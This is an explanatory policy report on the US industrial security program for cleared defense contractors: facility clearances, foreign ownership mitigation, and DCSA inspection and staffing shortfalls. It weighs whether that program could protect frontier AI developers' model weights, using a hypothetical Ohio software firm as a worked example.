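# The US industrial security program for cleared defense contractors as a model for frontier AI developers

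## What is the industrial security program, and how does a private company come to hold secrets?

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) is the US program that allows private companies to hold and work with classified information. A company enters it by obtaining a facility clearance, the government's decision that the company itself, rather than any individual employee, is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. To get and keep that clearance, the company must find a sponsor, have its senior managers undergo background investigations, limit foreign influence and accept government inspections. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, clears and inspects most companies in the program and vets most of the personnel. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to *Industrial Security* (2026),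 an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their most valuable asset is their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. If the United States wanted these companies to protect their weights from foreign intelligence services, it already has a working method of binding private firms to guard secrets, the industrial security program. How well that method would suit AI developers depends on its details, especially whose information it protects.

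### One program in place of many

Before 1993, various federal agencies ran their own industrial security programs, so a company with several government customers could face several sets of rules. President George H. W. Bush replaced these with a single program on 6 January 1993, when he signed *Executive Order 12829* (1993), available from the National Archives. The order requires that classified information held by contractors get protection equivalent to what it gets inside the executive branch. It also requires the program to serve the country's economic and technological interests, which "redundant, overlapping, or unnecessary requirements" would harm. This second aim was an important part of the order. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program*, an archived web page of the Information Security Oversight Office, puts cost savings before protection in describing the order's purpose.

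That office (ISOO) is a unit of the National Archives and oversees policy for the whole program. Its director issues directives that bind federal agencies, reports to the President at least once a year, and chairs an advisory committee of agency and company representatives. The order assigns the day-to-day work to the Secretary of Defense, who, as executive agent, issues the operating manual, decides which companies and employees are eligible, and inspects them.

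Two regulations in Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) put the order into practice. Part 2004, which ISOO first issued in 2006, sets out what agencies must do. ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018) revised it to add rules against insider threats and bring in two more supervising agencies. Part 117 is the program's operating manual, the NISPOM, and contains the rules for companies. For most of its history, the manual was a Defense Department publication that bound companies through their contracts. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) made it a federal regulation, which took effect on 24 February 2021 and gave contractors six months to comply with most of it.

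Five cognizant security agencies have authority over companies in the program: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Each supervises the classified work in its own field. The Department of Energy, for example, controls access to nuclear weapons data. In practice, most companies deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which acts for the Defense Department and, by agreement, for 35 other agencies. The Government Accountability Office estimates that DCSA covers 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts.

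### A software firm applies, or rather does not

Alder Point Software is a hypothetical company with eighty employees in Ohio. Its founder is also chief executive, and a venture capital fund has a seat on the board. Alder Point sells a program that predicts when machine parts will fail. An aerospace company that maintains aircraft for the Air Force wants to run the program on maintenance records, some of which are classified Secret.

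Alder Point cannot request its own clearance. Section 117.9 of the manual, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations), allows only a government contracting office or a contractor that already holds a clearance to sponsor a company. Here, the aerospace company can sponsor Alder Point. It may do so whenever the firm needs classified access to take part, including during bidding. If Alder Point can prepare its bid without seeing classified information, it can bid first and go through clearance later.

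The sponsor has to show DCSA that the need is real. It sends a description of the work and DD Form 254, the contract's classification specification, where the customer states which parts of the work are classified, at what level, and what kinds of access the contractor will need. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide by Jones on the job board ClearedJobs.Net, cites a 2023 DCSA memo according to which the agency was rejecting 53 percent of sponsorship packages. It also cites a DCSA briefing in which the common grounds for rejection included the lack of any obvious need for classified access. A contract that requires only background checks or entry to a military base does not establish that need.

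Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends Alder Point a welcome email. Within 20 days of that email, the company must submit its governance documents and forms. Within 45 days, it must submit investigation requests and fingerprints for the managers who need clearance.

Two of the forms matter most. By signing DD Form 441, the security agreement with the Department of Defense, the company agrees to follow the manual and admit government inspectors. Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, asks about foreign ties such as shareholders, directors, debts and contracts, and an officer of the company signs it. DCSA uses the answers to assess foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which is a foreign interest's power to affect a company's management in ways that could expose secrets or harm classified contracts. If the venture fund had a large foreign backer with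 a say in Alder Point's affairs, the clearance would wait until the parties adopted a FOCI mitigation instrument, which limits the foreign owner's power and can range from a board resolution to a proxy agreement.

This check is separate from that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk whether or not the target holds secrets. CFIUS can let a deal go ahead on conditions set out in a national security agreement, a binding contract between its member agencies and the parties to the deal.

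DCSA then measures the firm against nine conditions. The company must:

- need access to classified information for a legitimate requirement of the United States or a foreign government, where the access is consistent with US national security interests;
- exist under the laws of the United States, a state, a territory or a recognized tribe;
- have its location in the United States or its territories;
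- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business;
- have three security officials who hold clearances and whom the government has not barred from its contracts;
- be free of FOCI to a degree that would make a clearance inconsistent with the national interest;
- keep enough cleared employees to carry out the rule;
- pose no unacceptable risk to national security;
- meet whatever further requirements the supervising agency or the law lays down.

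A company can check some of these requirements for itself, such as its place of incorporation, but it can meet all of those and still fail because others depend on the supervising agency's judgment. The eCFR text explicitly refers to that judgment for both foreign influence and unacceptable risk.

The three officials are a senior management official, who is accountable for the whole facility and cannot delegate that accountability; a facility security officer, who runs security day to day; and an insider threat program senior official. In a firm of eighty, one employee may hold more than one of these posts. All three are among the key management personnel, the directors and executives who must be cleared or formally excluded from classified information before the company can get its own clearance. At Alder Point, the founder would need a clearance as senior management official. The venture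 fund's director would also count as key management personnel, because eCFR's *Procedures*, the text of section 117.7, includes officials with direct or indirect authority to influence the company's management. DCSA would then decide whether to clear that director or let the board exclude them by resolution.

While the investigations run, DCSA may grant an interim clearance at its sole discretion. It publishes no average time for a final clearance, but the available figures suggest that paperwork causes much of the delay. Jones, citing DCSA's December 2025 newsletter, reports that the agency receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, often because the ownership chart does not show who controls the ultimate parent. Citing DCSA's budget papers, Jones also reports that the agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025 and had 247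 cases pending. These figures are second-hand, from a site that sells recruitment services to cleared employers, and Jones notes that the budget papers contradict one another about earlier years. The government charges no fee for a clearance, but the company must pay the cost of meeting the rules.

### Levels, storage and people

Facility clearances follow the three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if it could be expected to cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage. A clearance at one level also covers the levels below it. A prime contractor must hold a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even when the subcontractors handle all the classified material, so the aerospace company cannot give Alder Point Top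 Secret work if it holds only a Secret clearance.

Access to some information requires more than a clearance at the right level. Nuclear weapons data, communications security material and compartmented intelligence each have a controlling agency that decides who gets access. These three categories, along with Top Secret information and special access programs, are the most sensitive and are called proscribed information. Some foreign-owned companies need special approval to access it.

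A company needs one approval to see secrets and another to keep them. Alder Point's engineers might do all their classified work at an Air Force base or in the aerospace company's building. DCSA calls the offices of such firms "non-possessing" facilities, meaning that they have no classified material on site and no computers that process it. Jones, citing GAO, puts their number at roughly 5,000, or 40 percent of the program. To keep the maintenance records at its own offices, a firm needs the second approval, which covers its ability to safeguard them. It may need approved safes, or a closed area if the material is too bulky or the work too continuous for a safe. A firm that processes classified data on its own computers must also appoint an information system security manager and get the government to authorize the system before using it.

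A company's cleared enclave is the part that handles classified information, with its own staff, rooms and networks. It might include most of the yard at a shipbuilder, while at Alder Point it could be one locked room, six people and a network not connected to the rest of the office.

A large company can also put its classified work into a subsidiary. DCSA assesses the parent and subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a clearance, the parent must hold one at the same level as the subsidiary or higher. If not, the parent can be named in an exclusion resolution, because the standard wording covers companies as well as people. A developer of commercial products with a small government business could therefore keep most of its organization away from classified work, but it would still face questions about who owns and controls it.

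A facility clearance belongs to the company, so each person at Alder Point who will see the records needs a personnel clearance as well. According to DCSA's *FAQs*, the personnel clearance process starts only after the employer has hired the applicant, or the applicant has accepted a written offer in writing, and only if the duties require access. The manual defines an authorized person as someone who has a favorable eligibility decision, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know the particular information. An Alder Point engineer with a Top Secret clearance would therefore have no right to read Secret records from a project she did not work on.

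In turn, if the company loses its eligibility, its employees lose their access to classified information through it, even if their own records are clean.

### What the company owes afterwards

A facility clearance lasts until the government terminates or revokes it, and the company has duties for as long as it holds the clearance.

Reporting is the broadest of these duties. Alder Point must tell the government about security violations, suspicious approaches to its staff, and changes such as a new owner or chief executive. It must also report adverse information about cleared employees, which the manual defines as anything that reflects badly on their integrity or character or suggests they may be unable to safeguard secrets. *32 CFR p117 National Industrial Security Prog Op Manual NISPOM 2020* (2020), the notice that announced the regulation, also requires employees to report activities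 that could affect their eligibility, including foreign travel and contacts, and requires the supervising agencies to analyze the reports for threats.

Between such reports, the government monitors cleared people through continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks in place of the old reinvestigation every five or ten years. The manual's 2024 edition still describes the earlier "continuous evaluation", in which automated checks only supplement scheduled reinvestigations.

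The company briefs employees when they first get access, gives them refresher training after that, and debriefs them when that access ends. It must also run an insider threat program, which gathers and combines information that might point to an employee who could do harm, knowingly or not. In a firm the size of Alder Point, one official with access to personnel files, computer logs and security records could run the program. The official has to look for patterns that no single department would notice, such as late-night downloads by someone who has just received a poor appraisal.

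At least once a year, the company must inspect its own classified work, systems and insider threat program, write a formal report and keep it for the government's next visit. The senior management official then certifies in writing to the supervising agency that the inspection took place, that the other key managers have been told the results and that the company has corrected the problems it found. The government also conducts its own reviews, usually with notice, and a company that refuses one cannot keep its clearance.

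The penalties work by threatening the company's revenue. DCSA can invalidate a clearance, which bars the firm from new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the customer agrees. If a company cannot or will not protect classified information, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must return all classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Revocation could ruin a defense contractor that depends on classified work, whereas Alder Point, which sells mostly to commercial factories, would lose one customer.

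### Whose secrets

All of these duties apply to classified information, which has a narrow legal meaning. ISOO defines it as information that the government designates, under the executive order on classification or the Atomic Energy Act, as requiring protection in the interest of national security. The order, Executive Order 13526 of 2009, covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Alder Point's source code therefore stays outside the program even if the firm holds a Top Secret clearance. Some of the government's own sensitive material is also outside the program. Agencies have separate rules for what they call controlled unclassified information, and section 117.7 places compliance with those rules outside the manual's scope.

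Model weights, like Alder Point's source code, are the developer's private property and generally unclassified. A frontier AI developer could obtain a facility clearance, build a cleared enclave for an agency's documents, pass every review, and still keep the weights of its best model on an ordinary commercial network without breaking any rule in Part 117. The program would protect the agency's documents but not the weights, which a foreign intelligence service might most want to steal.

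Weights could become classified through training on classified material. The manual covers classified information that contractors develop as well as information that the government discloses to them, and employees who build on classified source material must apply its classification to what they make. If a developer trained a copy of its model on Secret documents inside the enclave, the government would very probably treat the resulting weights as Secret, while the original weights would stay unclassified.

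The program's purpose also limits who can join. The first of the nine conditions is a need for access to classified information, and DCSA can end a clearance when that need ends. A developer whose only secrets are its own could not join even if it wanted to, because a sponsor could not show that it needed access. Companies that do join face scrutiny of their owners, directors and senior executives, far beyond the enclave itself. Alder Point would face this scrutiny because of one contract and a locked room. A regime for AI developers could apply equally broad scrutiny, but it would need a different legal basis, since a developer's need for government secrets has little to do with how dangerous the theft of its weights would be.

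## How does the government measure and neutralise foreign ownership, control or influence?

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has power over its management. The test covers such power "whether or not exercised, and whether or not exercisable", according to DCSA's web page *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence*.

The two regulations differ slightly on whose power counts as foreign ownership, control or influence. eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, the text of the directive to agencies, refers throughout to a "foreign interest", which can be a private company or person. Section 117.11 of the manual, in eCFR's text, also begins with a foreign interest but then refers to power that a "foreign government" exercises or could exercise. DCSA's page follows the wider version, so a private foreign investor is enough to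 raise the question of whether a company is under FOCI.

An applicant under FOCI must wait for its clearance, but a company that already has one can usually keep it while negotiating mitigation measures in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is at risk. DCSA invalidates the clearance if the company will not negotiate, and revokes it if no measure could remove the danger. The stated policy is to allow foreign investment that is consistent with national security, so the measures aim to keep foreign owners away from classified information while letting them stay invested.

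### Nine questions

DCSA learns about foreign ties mainly from Standard Form 328 (SF 328), which Alder Point would submit with its application and update after any significant change. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), the General Services Administration's page for the form, dates the current revision to February 2026. Jones, in *FOCI and the SF-328*, reports that this revision has nine questions, with thresholds that match those in the previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). In substance, the questions are:

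1. Does any foreign person own or subscribe to 5 percent or more of any class of the company's stock, units or total capital commitment, directly or indirectly?
2. Does the company own 10 percent or more of any foreign interest, directly or through subsidiaries and affiliates?
3. Does any foreign person sit on its governing body or hold a management position?
4. Does any foreign person have the power, used or unused, to control the appointment of its directors or managers, or to control any of its decisions?
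5. Does it have any contracts, agreements, grants, side letters or other arrangements with a foreign person?
6. Does it have any debts, liabilities or obligations to a foreign person?
7. In its last fiscal year, did it get 5 percent or more of its revenue or net income from one foreign person, or 15 percent or more from foreign persons in total?
8. Do any of its managers also hold positions with a foreign person, or act as a consultant or representative for one?
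9. Does any other information suggest that a foreign person could influence the company in a way that exposes government information or harms government contracts?

A "foreign person" can be a company as well as an individual, and the term includes any entity that a foreign person controls. An investment fund registered in Delaware is therefore a foreign person if a foreigner controls it.

The 5 percent threshold in the first question applies to each class of stock separately, so an investor with 6 percent of one class of preferred shares would exceed it even if those shares were a tiny part of the whole company. The instructions also tell companies to identify holders from the same country, or from affiliated entities, whose combined interest reaches 5 percent. Jones takes this to mean that no single holder needs to reach 5 percent. Where a broker or nominee holds the shares, the company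 has to look for the investor behind them.

Question 4 has no percentage threshold. A company would have to answer yes if a foreign shareholder with a 2 percent stake had a contractual right to veto the annual budget, even if the shareholder had never used it. For the same reason, the company must attach the documents that define its directors' powers, such as its bylaws or partnership agreement.

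Questions 5 and 6 have no minimum either. A company with many small foreign contracts outside defense and nuclear work can summarize them by country if they make up less than 5 percent of gross income. But it must always name the foreign suppliers it uses for government contracts and foreign firms that provide important services such as recruitment, accounting or information technology. For debt, it must disclose the collateral, any right to convert the loan into shares, and any terms that would let the lender take over operations. A loan from a foreign-owned American bank counts as foreign debt.

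Recent changes have made the form more demanding. Holland & Knight's *Are We All Clear?* (2025), a law firm's podcast on clearances, highlights a cut in the threshold for total foreign revenue from 30 percent to 15 percent. This affects even companies with no foreign shareholders, because large export sales can put them over the threshold. Mondaq's *Dealmakers on Notice* adds that foreign investors with board rights, information rights or special side arrangements will need to make sure the company understands these rights and discloses them where required.

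The government estimates that the form takes an average of 100 minutes to complete across all companies that file it, but those with extensive foreign business describe a much larger task. At a March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee, industry representative Jane Dinkel asked DCSA to narrow the question about foreign agreements because answering it took months of coordination inside companies. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record her request and another for more than the current 30 days to report significant changes. The minutes call the item Question 11, but it matches question 5 on the form. Companies can lose their clearance for omissions, and knowingly false statements are a federal crime.

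### From answers to a decision

A yes on the form does not disqualify the company. It leads DCSA to decide whether the company is under FOCI, how much risk this creates, and what would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Section 117.11 lists eight factors for the agency to consider together:

- any record of espionage against American targets, whether economic or governmental;
- any enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without authorization;
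- the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts;
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see;
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign interest, including whether it is a majority or minority one and who the parent companies are at each level;
- the security and information-sharing agreements between the United States and the foreign country;
- any ownership or control by a foreign government;
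- anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the company.

The regulation sets no weights or passing score. Two companies with identical shareholdings could get different results because their investors come from different countries or because one company needs access to more sensitive information. This flexibility lets DCSA respond to an unusual deal, but investors cannot predict the result from the ownership chart alone. A company can dispute a finding through the agency's appeal channels.

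When the problem is something other than ownership, the remedy usually addresses it directly. The company can renegotiate or end a foreign loan, find other customers to reduce its dependence on foreign income, or move its classified work into a separate unit. It can also assign particular directors to oversee the risk.

A cleared company negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer must notify DCSA when negotiations begin, identify the buyer and submit a plan for dealing with the resulting FOCI. If CFIUS also reviews the deal, its review runs in parallel with DCSA's.

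### Five instruments for foreign ownership

For foreign ownership, section 117.11 offers five standard instruments, which the following table compares. DCSA can also combine them.

| Instrument | When it can be enough | What the foreign owner keeps | Who sits on the board | What the company may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a seat | Its shares and votes | The existing directors, with nobody representing the owner | No special limit |
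| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a seat but does not effectively own or control the company | Its shares, votes and seat | The owner's representative and at least one cleared outside director | No special limit |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | A direct voice in the business, but no board majority | The owner's representatives, in a minority, alongside outside directors and cleared officers | Proscribed information only with special approval or an exemption |
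| Voting trust | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | The financial benefit and a say in some major transactions | The trustees, who also hold legal title to the shares | No special limit |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Legal title, the financial benefit and a say in some major transactions | The proxy holders, who vote the shares | No special limit |

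"No special limit" means that the instrument adds no restriction to those in the company's clearance and contracts.

The board resolution is the simplest of the five. The directors identify the foreign shareholder, describe its holding, and certify that the shareholder does not need classified information and that they can keep it from getting any. They confirm this to DCSA every year. The directive to agencies also requires the directors to certify that they will not let the shareholder's representatives hold positions that could allow them to influence the company's classified work.

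A security control agreement and a special security agreement both let the foreign owner have representatives on the board. They differ in who controls the company. Under a special security agreement, the owner may hold most of the shares but cannot appoint most of the directors. The owner's representatives can discuss budgets, products and strategy, but they have no right to classified information.

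Voting trusts and proxy agreements take the foreign owner out of management almost entirely. The trustees or proxy holders, who are cleared US citizens, cast the owner's votes and can act independently of it. The owner's officers and directors cannot serve alongside them. The agreement may still require the owner's consent to a merger, a sale of most of the assets, a mortgage on them, dissolution or a bankruptcy filing. The company must also have the organization and finances to survive as a business without the owner. A company that lost money every year and relied on its foreign parent for cash would have trouble meeting this condition.

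Jones points out that the instruments that most restrict a foreign owner place the fewest limits on the company's classified work. A controlling owner must therefore choose between keeping a voice in the business and letting the company take the most sensitive contracts without special approval.

A special security agreement would protect a frontier AI developer's weights poorly, because its access restrictions cover only classified information. The foreign owner's directors could still take part in decisions about the company's main commercial product. A proxy agreement would protect the weights better because the owner would lose control of the whole company, but this protection would be a side effect of a measure designed for government secrets.

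In exceptional circumstances, DCSA can give a company that cannot or will not accept any of these measures limited eligibility for a single, narrowly defined contract. The government customer must confirm that access is essential, and the directive requires the customer to accept the risk of leaving the FOCI in place. Normally, the United States must also have an industrial security agreement with the owner's country. Limited eligibility is not available for proscribed information if a foreign government owns or controls the company.

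### The people and plans behind an agreement

An outside director, trustee or proxy holder must be a US citizen living in the United States, with a clearance at the same level as the company's. New appointees must have had no earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. According to Jones, DCSA guidance extends this requirement to their immediate family. DCSA may also consider how many other boards an appointee serves on.

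Outside directors must be able to keep the foreign owner separate from the company's classified work, while trustees and proxy holders must be able to insulate the entire company from the owner. A proxy holder therefore has to make ordinary business decisions, including those about products and spending, that an outside director can share with the owner's representatives.

Every instrument except the board resolution requires a Government Security Committee, a permanent committee of the board. Its members are the outside directors, trustees or proxy holders, and the directors who are also cleared officers of the company. They make sure that the company follows the security rules and that violations are investigated promptly. The facility security officer advises the committee and works under its authority. Management can appoint or replace that officer only if the committee's chair agrees.

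DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year to examine how the agreement is working. The chair also submits an annual report, which must describe every breach, including accidental ones, and any changes in ownership, organization or key managers. Much of the information DCSA regularly receives about the agreement comes from the company itself.

Agreements of this kind can look sound on paper while the two companies share offices, email systems and accountants. DCSA therefore requires supporting plans, depending on how the company operates, and does not treat the mitigation as final until it has approved the ones it requires:

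- The technology control plan sets out how the company will keep non-US citizens, including its own employees and visitors, from information they have no authorization to see. It can require distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. All companies under the four agreements need one.
- The electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from those of the foreign owner and its affiliates. It must include a diagram showing which networks they share, and it addresses matters such as firewalls, remote administration and separate email servers.
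- The affiliated operations plan covers services that the company and its owner provide to each other, directly or through another supplier. If the parent runs the payroll or hosts the software, DCSA has to approve the arrangement.
- The facilities location plan deals with offices close to those of the parent or an affiliate. In general, the company cannot share an address with either.

If a company works closely with its foreign owner, the plans may disrupt it more than the change to its board. For example, a software company that trained its products on its parent's computers would have to document its connection to them and show that no classified information could reach the parent through it.

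### Access to the most sensitive information

A company under a special security agreement normally needs a national interest determination before it can see proscribed information, which includes Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. The determination is a decision that the company's access is consistent with US national security interests. It can apply to one contract, a project or a whole program.

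DCSA's part of the decision is enough for Top Secret information and special access programs. For other categories, the agency that controls the information must also agree. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence decides on compartmented intelligence, the Department of Energy on nuclear weapons data and the National Security Agency on communications security material. If one of them refuses, the company cannot see that agency's information, but it can still use any other category it has approval for.

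The controlling agency has 30 days to agree, refuse or ask for more information. Jones, citing the 2020 rulemaking for the manual, puts the minimum wait at 60 days when another agency must agree, because DCSA's own assessment can take up to 30 days first. A company does not need the controlling agency to agree again when it renews the same contract or receives another task under it, if its access requirements stay the same.

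Congress removed this step for some companies with owners in allied countries through section 842 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, effective 1 October 2020. The exemption covers companies under special security agreements whose ultimate and intermediate foreign parents are all in countries belonging to the US "national technology and industrial base", a legal grouping of the United States and close allies. Crowell & Moring's *NISPOM, Including Revised Personal Reporting Requirements and Reduced FOCI Mitigation Burden, Codified* (2020) listed those allies as Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, as did Jones in July 2026. Jones reads the condition strictly, so an American subsidiary would not qualify if its British parent held it through a company in a country outside the group.

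BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British defense company BAE Systems plc, has operated under a special security agreement. The agreement lets the parent own a major supplier to the US military and take part in its business decisions without access to the subsidiary's US classified information. The exemption would spare such a company the determination if every parent above it were in one of the listed countries, but the company would still need its outside directors, Government Security Committee and supporting plans.

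### One company with three different shareholders

Suppose a German machine maker invests in Alder Point Software, the hypothetical Ohio company that wants to work on Secret maintenance records for the Air Force. Americans own all the other shares.

The German company's 4 percent stake, with no board seat or special rights, is below the threshold in question 1. Under question 5, Alder Point would still have to disclose any agreement with this shareholder. DCSA would probably find no FOCI and require no mitigation instrument. The result could change if the German company also had a veto over Alder Point's budget or provided a large share of its revenue. DCSA might then ask Alder Point to change the contract or find other customers.

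If the German company held 15 percent of Alder Point and had the right to choose a director, Alder Point would answer yes to question 1. It would also have to disclose that right (question 4) and, if the director were foreign, that person (question 3). Since Americans would still control the company, a security control agreement would be the natural choice. Alder Point would add at least one cleared outside director, set up a Government Security Committee and write a technology control plan. The German company's director could vote on ordinary business but would have no access to the maintenance records. If the German company had the same stake but no right to a board seat, a board resolution might be enough.

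With a 60 percent stake, the German company would control Alder Point. Under a special security agreement, it could appoint a minority of the directors, and Alder Point could work on the Secret records as long as they contained no proscribed information. If the Air Force later wanted Alder Point to analyze Top Secret data, Alder Point would need a national interest determination, because the exemption does not cover Germany. If the German company instead gave its voting rights to proxy holders, Alder Point could compete for the Top Secret work without the determination.

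The regulation does not tie any of these instruments to a particular ownership percentage. DCSA looks at a shareholder's actual power over the company, so one with 15 percent and strong contractual rights could need stricter treatment than one with 30 percent and no role in management.

### Extending the test to unclassified work

Until recently, a company that never needed classified information could generally avoid this process. Congress began to change that with section 847 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020. It requires companies with Defense Department contracts or subcontracts above $5 million, even for entirely unclassified work, to disclose whether they are under FOCI and who their beneficial owners are, meaning those with the real power to vote or sell the shares. The Department of Defense (2024) issued a policy for assessing these companies, effective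 13 May 2024.

The department proposed the necessary contract rules in the Federal Register (2026) on 7 May 2026, more than six years after Congress passed the law. Companies would submit SF 328 to DCSA through its online National Industrial Security System. Contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a covered contract unless the company had "eligible" status in that system. If the buying office found a risk that the company could reduce, the company would have to agree to countermeasures at the time of the award and implement them within 90 days.

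The duties would continue during the contract. If a company found that a change might have put it under FOCI, it would have three business days to report the foreign owner's identity. If DCSA notified it of a risk, the company would have ten business days to start carrying out the agency's recommendations. Subcontractors at every level would face the same requirements if their own contracts exceeded $5 million.

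The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 entities, of which 57 percent are small businesses. It reached this figure by multiplying the average number of companies winning such contracts, 3,774, by an assumed two bidders per award and an assumed average of five subcontractors per winning company. The law firm Pillsbury calls the result a nearly 20-fold expansion of FOCI review. That would imply an earlier total of about 1,900 entities, far below the 12,519 cleared facilities that Jones, citing GAO, gives for fiscal year 2023. The new group would be about three times as large as the group of all cleared facilities, which also have to file SF 328. Jones found no federal figure for how many cleared facilities operate under mitigation, so it is hard to say which comparison better reflects the extra work for DCSA.

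Contracts for commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior Defense Department official decided that a particular contract created a risk because of "sensitive data, systems, or processes". The department has not yet chosen this official. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports that contract lawyers and industry groups have complained that the exemption is unclear and that the rule could delay purchases.

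Other critics doubt that the deadlines are workable. Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner* describes public comments that contrast the 90 days for countermeasures with DCSA reviews that often take 40 weeks or more. Commenters also noted that prime contractors cannot check the status of uncleared subcontractors that are not yet in the system. The law firm adds that the proposal does not specify which countermeasures would be acceptable for an uncleared company. Pillsbury expects the department to borrow from existing instruments, including proxy and special security agreements, and to use technology control plans widely.

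The comment period closed on 6 July 2026. *Unclassified Defense Contractors*, an article written after that date by the law firm Bradley, describes the proposal as not yet final, with its effective date and treatment of existing contracts unsettled.

If the rule takes effect in this form, the government will be able to examine and limit foreign influence at companies with no classified work, which it cannot do under the industrial security program. How far the rule reaches frontier AI developers would depend heavily on the commercial exemption. A developer that sold the Defense Department the same model it offered to other customers would probably be exempt by default. The senior official could remove the exemption for a particular contract, but the phrase "sensitive data, systems, or processes" leaves unclear whose data or systems must be at risk. It could arguably include the developer's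 own weights, although the department's explanation of the rule focuses on protecting its own information and intellectual property. A developer could also avoid the requirements by declining defense contracts above $5 million.

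## Who supervises cleared companies, and could the supervisor take on AI developers?

DCSA spends far more on vetting people than on inspecting companies. GAO reports that industrial security cost $163 million in fiscal year 2025, while personnel vetting has cost about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year. DCSA officials say they have little freedom to move money from one to the other. A regime for AI developers would need both vetting and inspections.

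### Inspectors and facilities

DCSA had 479 industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025, 329 of them in its four regions. Industrial security representatives inspect companies, in what DCSA calls security reviews, and advise them between reviews. Information system security professionals examine industry's computer systems that process classified information, of which there are about 5,500.

DCSA supervises the non-possessing facilities mostly remotely, through its National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, which had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors in June 2025. That leaves about 7,500 facilities for the regional staff, or roughly 23 per person. GAO held 12 focus groups with regional staff, and participants in all 12 criticized the center, including one who said that each facility the center returned to them was "a mess".

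### What a security review covers

Defense Department policy calls for a review every 12 months at facilities that hold classified material or operate under a FOCI mitigation instrument, and every 18 months at the rest. DCSA can schedule a review earlier or later depending on risk. A software tool called Safeguard scores each facility on 17 indicators, and regional staff prioritize companies that work on critical technologies.

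One representative can review a small firm with no classified material in a day, while a large site may need a team that includes computer specialists. Reviewers check whether the company trains its staff, keeps accurate records of who has access, reports what it must and protects its classified systems, as the manual requires. In September 2025, companies had yet to fix 1,032 weaknesses that DCSA had identified. Failures in procedures made up 22 percent, training and briefings 20 percent, decisions about access 16 percent and reporting 13 percent. Information system security accounted for only 11 percent.

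DCSA reminded contractors in *ISL 2026-01* (2026) that reviewers also assess their insider threat programs. Regional staff told GAO that many of these programs exist mainly on paper. One recalled asking a five-person firm about its program and hearing that they "look at each other and that's it".

At the end of a review, DCSA rates the company's protection of classified information as superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. A company with one of the top three ratings has 15 days to explain in writing how it has dealt with any weaknesses. After a marginal rating, DCSA should carry out a formal compliance review within 120 days, and after an unsatisfactory one, within 30 days. If the problems put classified information at risk, the agency can invalidate the facility clearance while the company corrects them, and revoke it if the company fails to do so.

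Companies report most security violations themselves. DCSA recorded 815 violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. Many were "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. By September, DCSA had closed 576 of the 815, after an average of 67 days.

### Too few reviews

DCSA cannot keep to its own review schedule. In fiscal year 2023, policy required reviews at 9,611 facilities, but the agency completed 3,618. It completed 4,634 in fiscal year 2025, still less than half if the requirement had not changed. DCSA officials say that for each year a facility goes without a review, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses.

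In June 2023 DCSA's director told the Pentagon that the agency had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry as required. The director's preferred option would have added 436 people to the regions over several years, including 230 industrial security representatives and 164 computer specialists. By September 2025 the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security had adopted none of the options. Its officials told GAO that the proposal lacked data and was not tied closely enough to policy requirements.

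DCSA gained 76 industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025, but 42 of them went to headquarters, partly for the new checks on unclassified contractors under section 847. The regional workforce was only about 3 percent larger than in 2021. GAO recommended that the Pentagon either deal with the shortage or openly accept the risk, for example by spacing reviews further apart. The Pentagon agreed and is considering longer intervals and a larger role for the Army, Navy and Air Force.

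Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve an update in its National Industrial Security System, and that a company can submit only one change at a time. That would be a problem for AI developers, whose ownership can change with each funding round. DCSA plans to spend about $163 million on replacing the system and to finish in fiscal year 2028.

### Vetting the people

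The personnel clearance process has three stages. In the first, initiation, the employer and the applicant submit a questionnaire and fingerprints. Investigators then check the applicant's background, including finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal record and drug use, and may interview neighbors and former employers. Finally, an adjudicator decides whether the applicant is eligible. DCSA adjudicates for the Defense Department and cleared industry.

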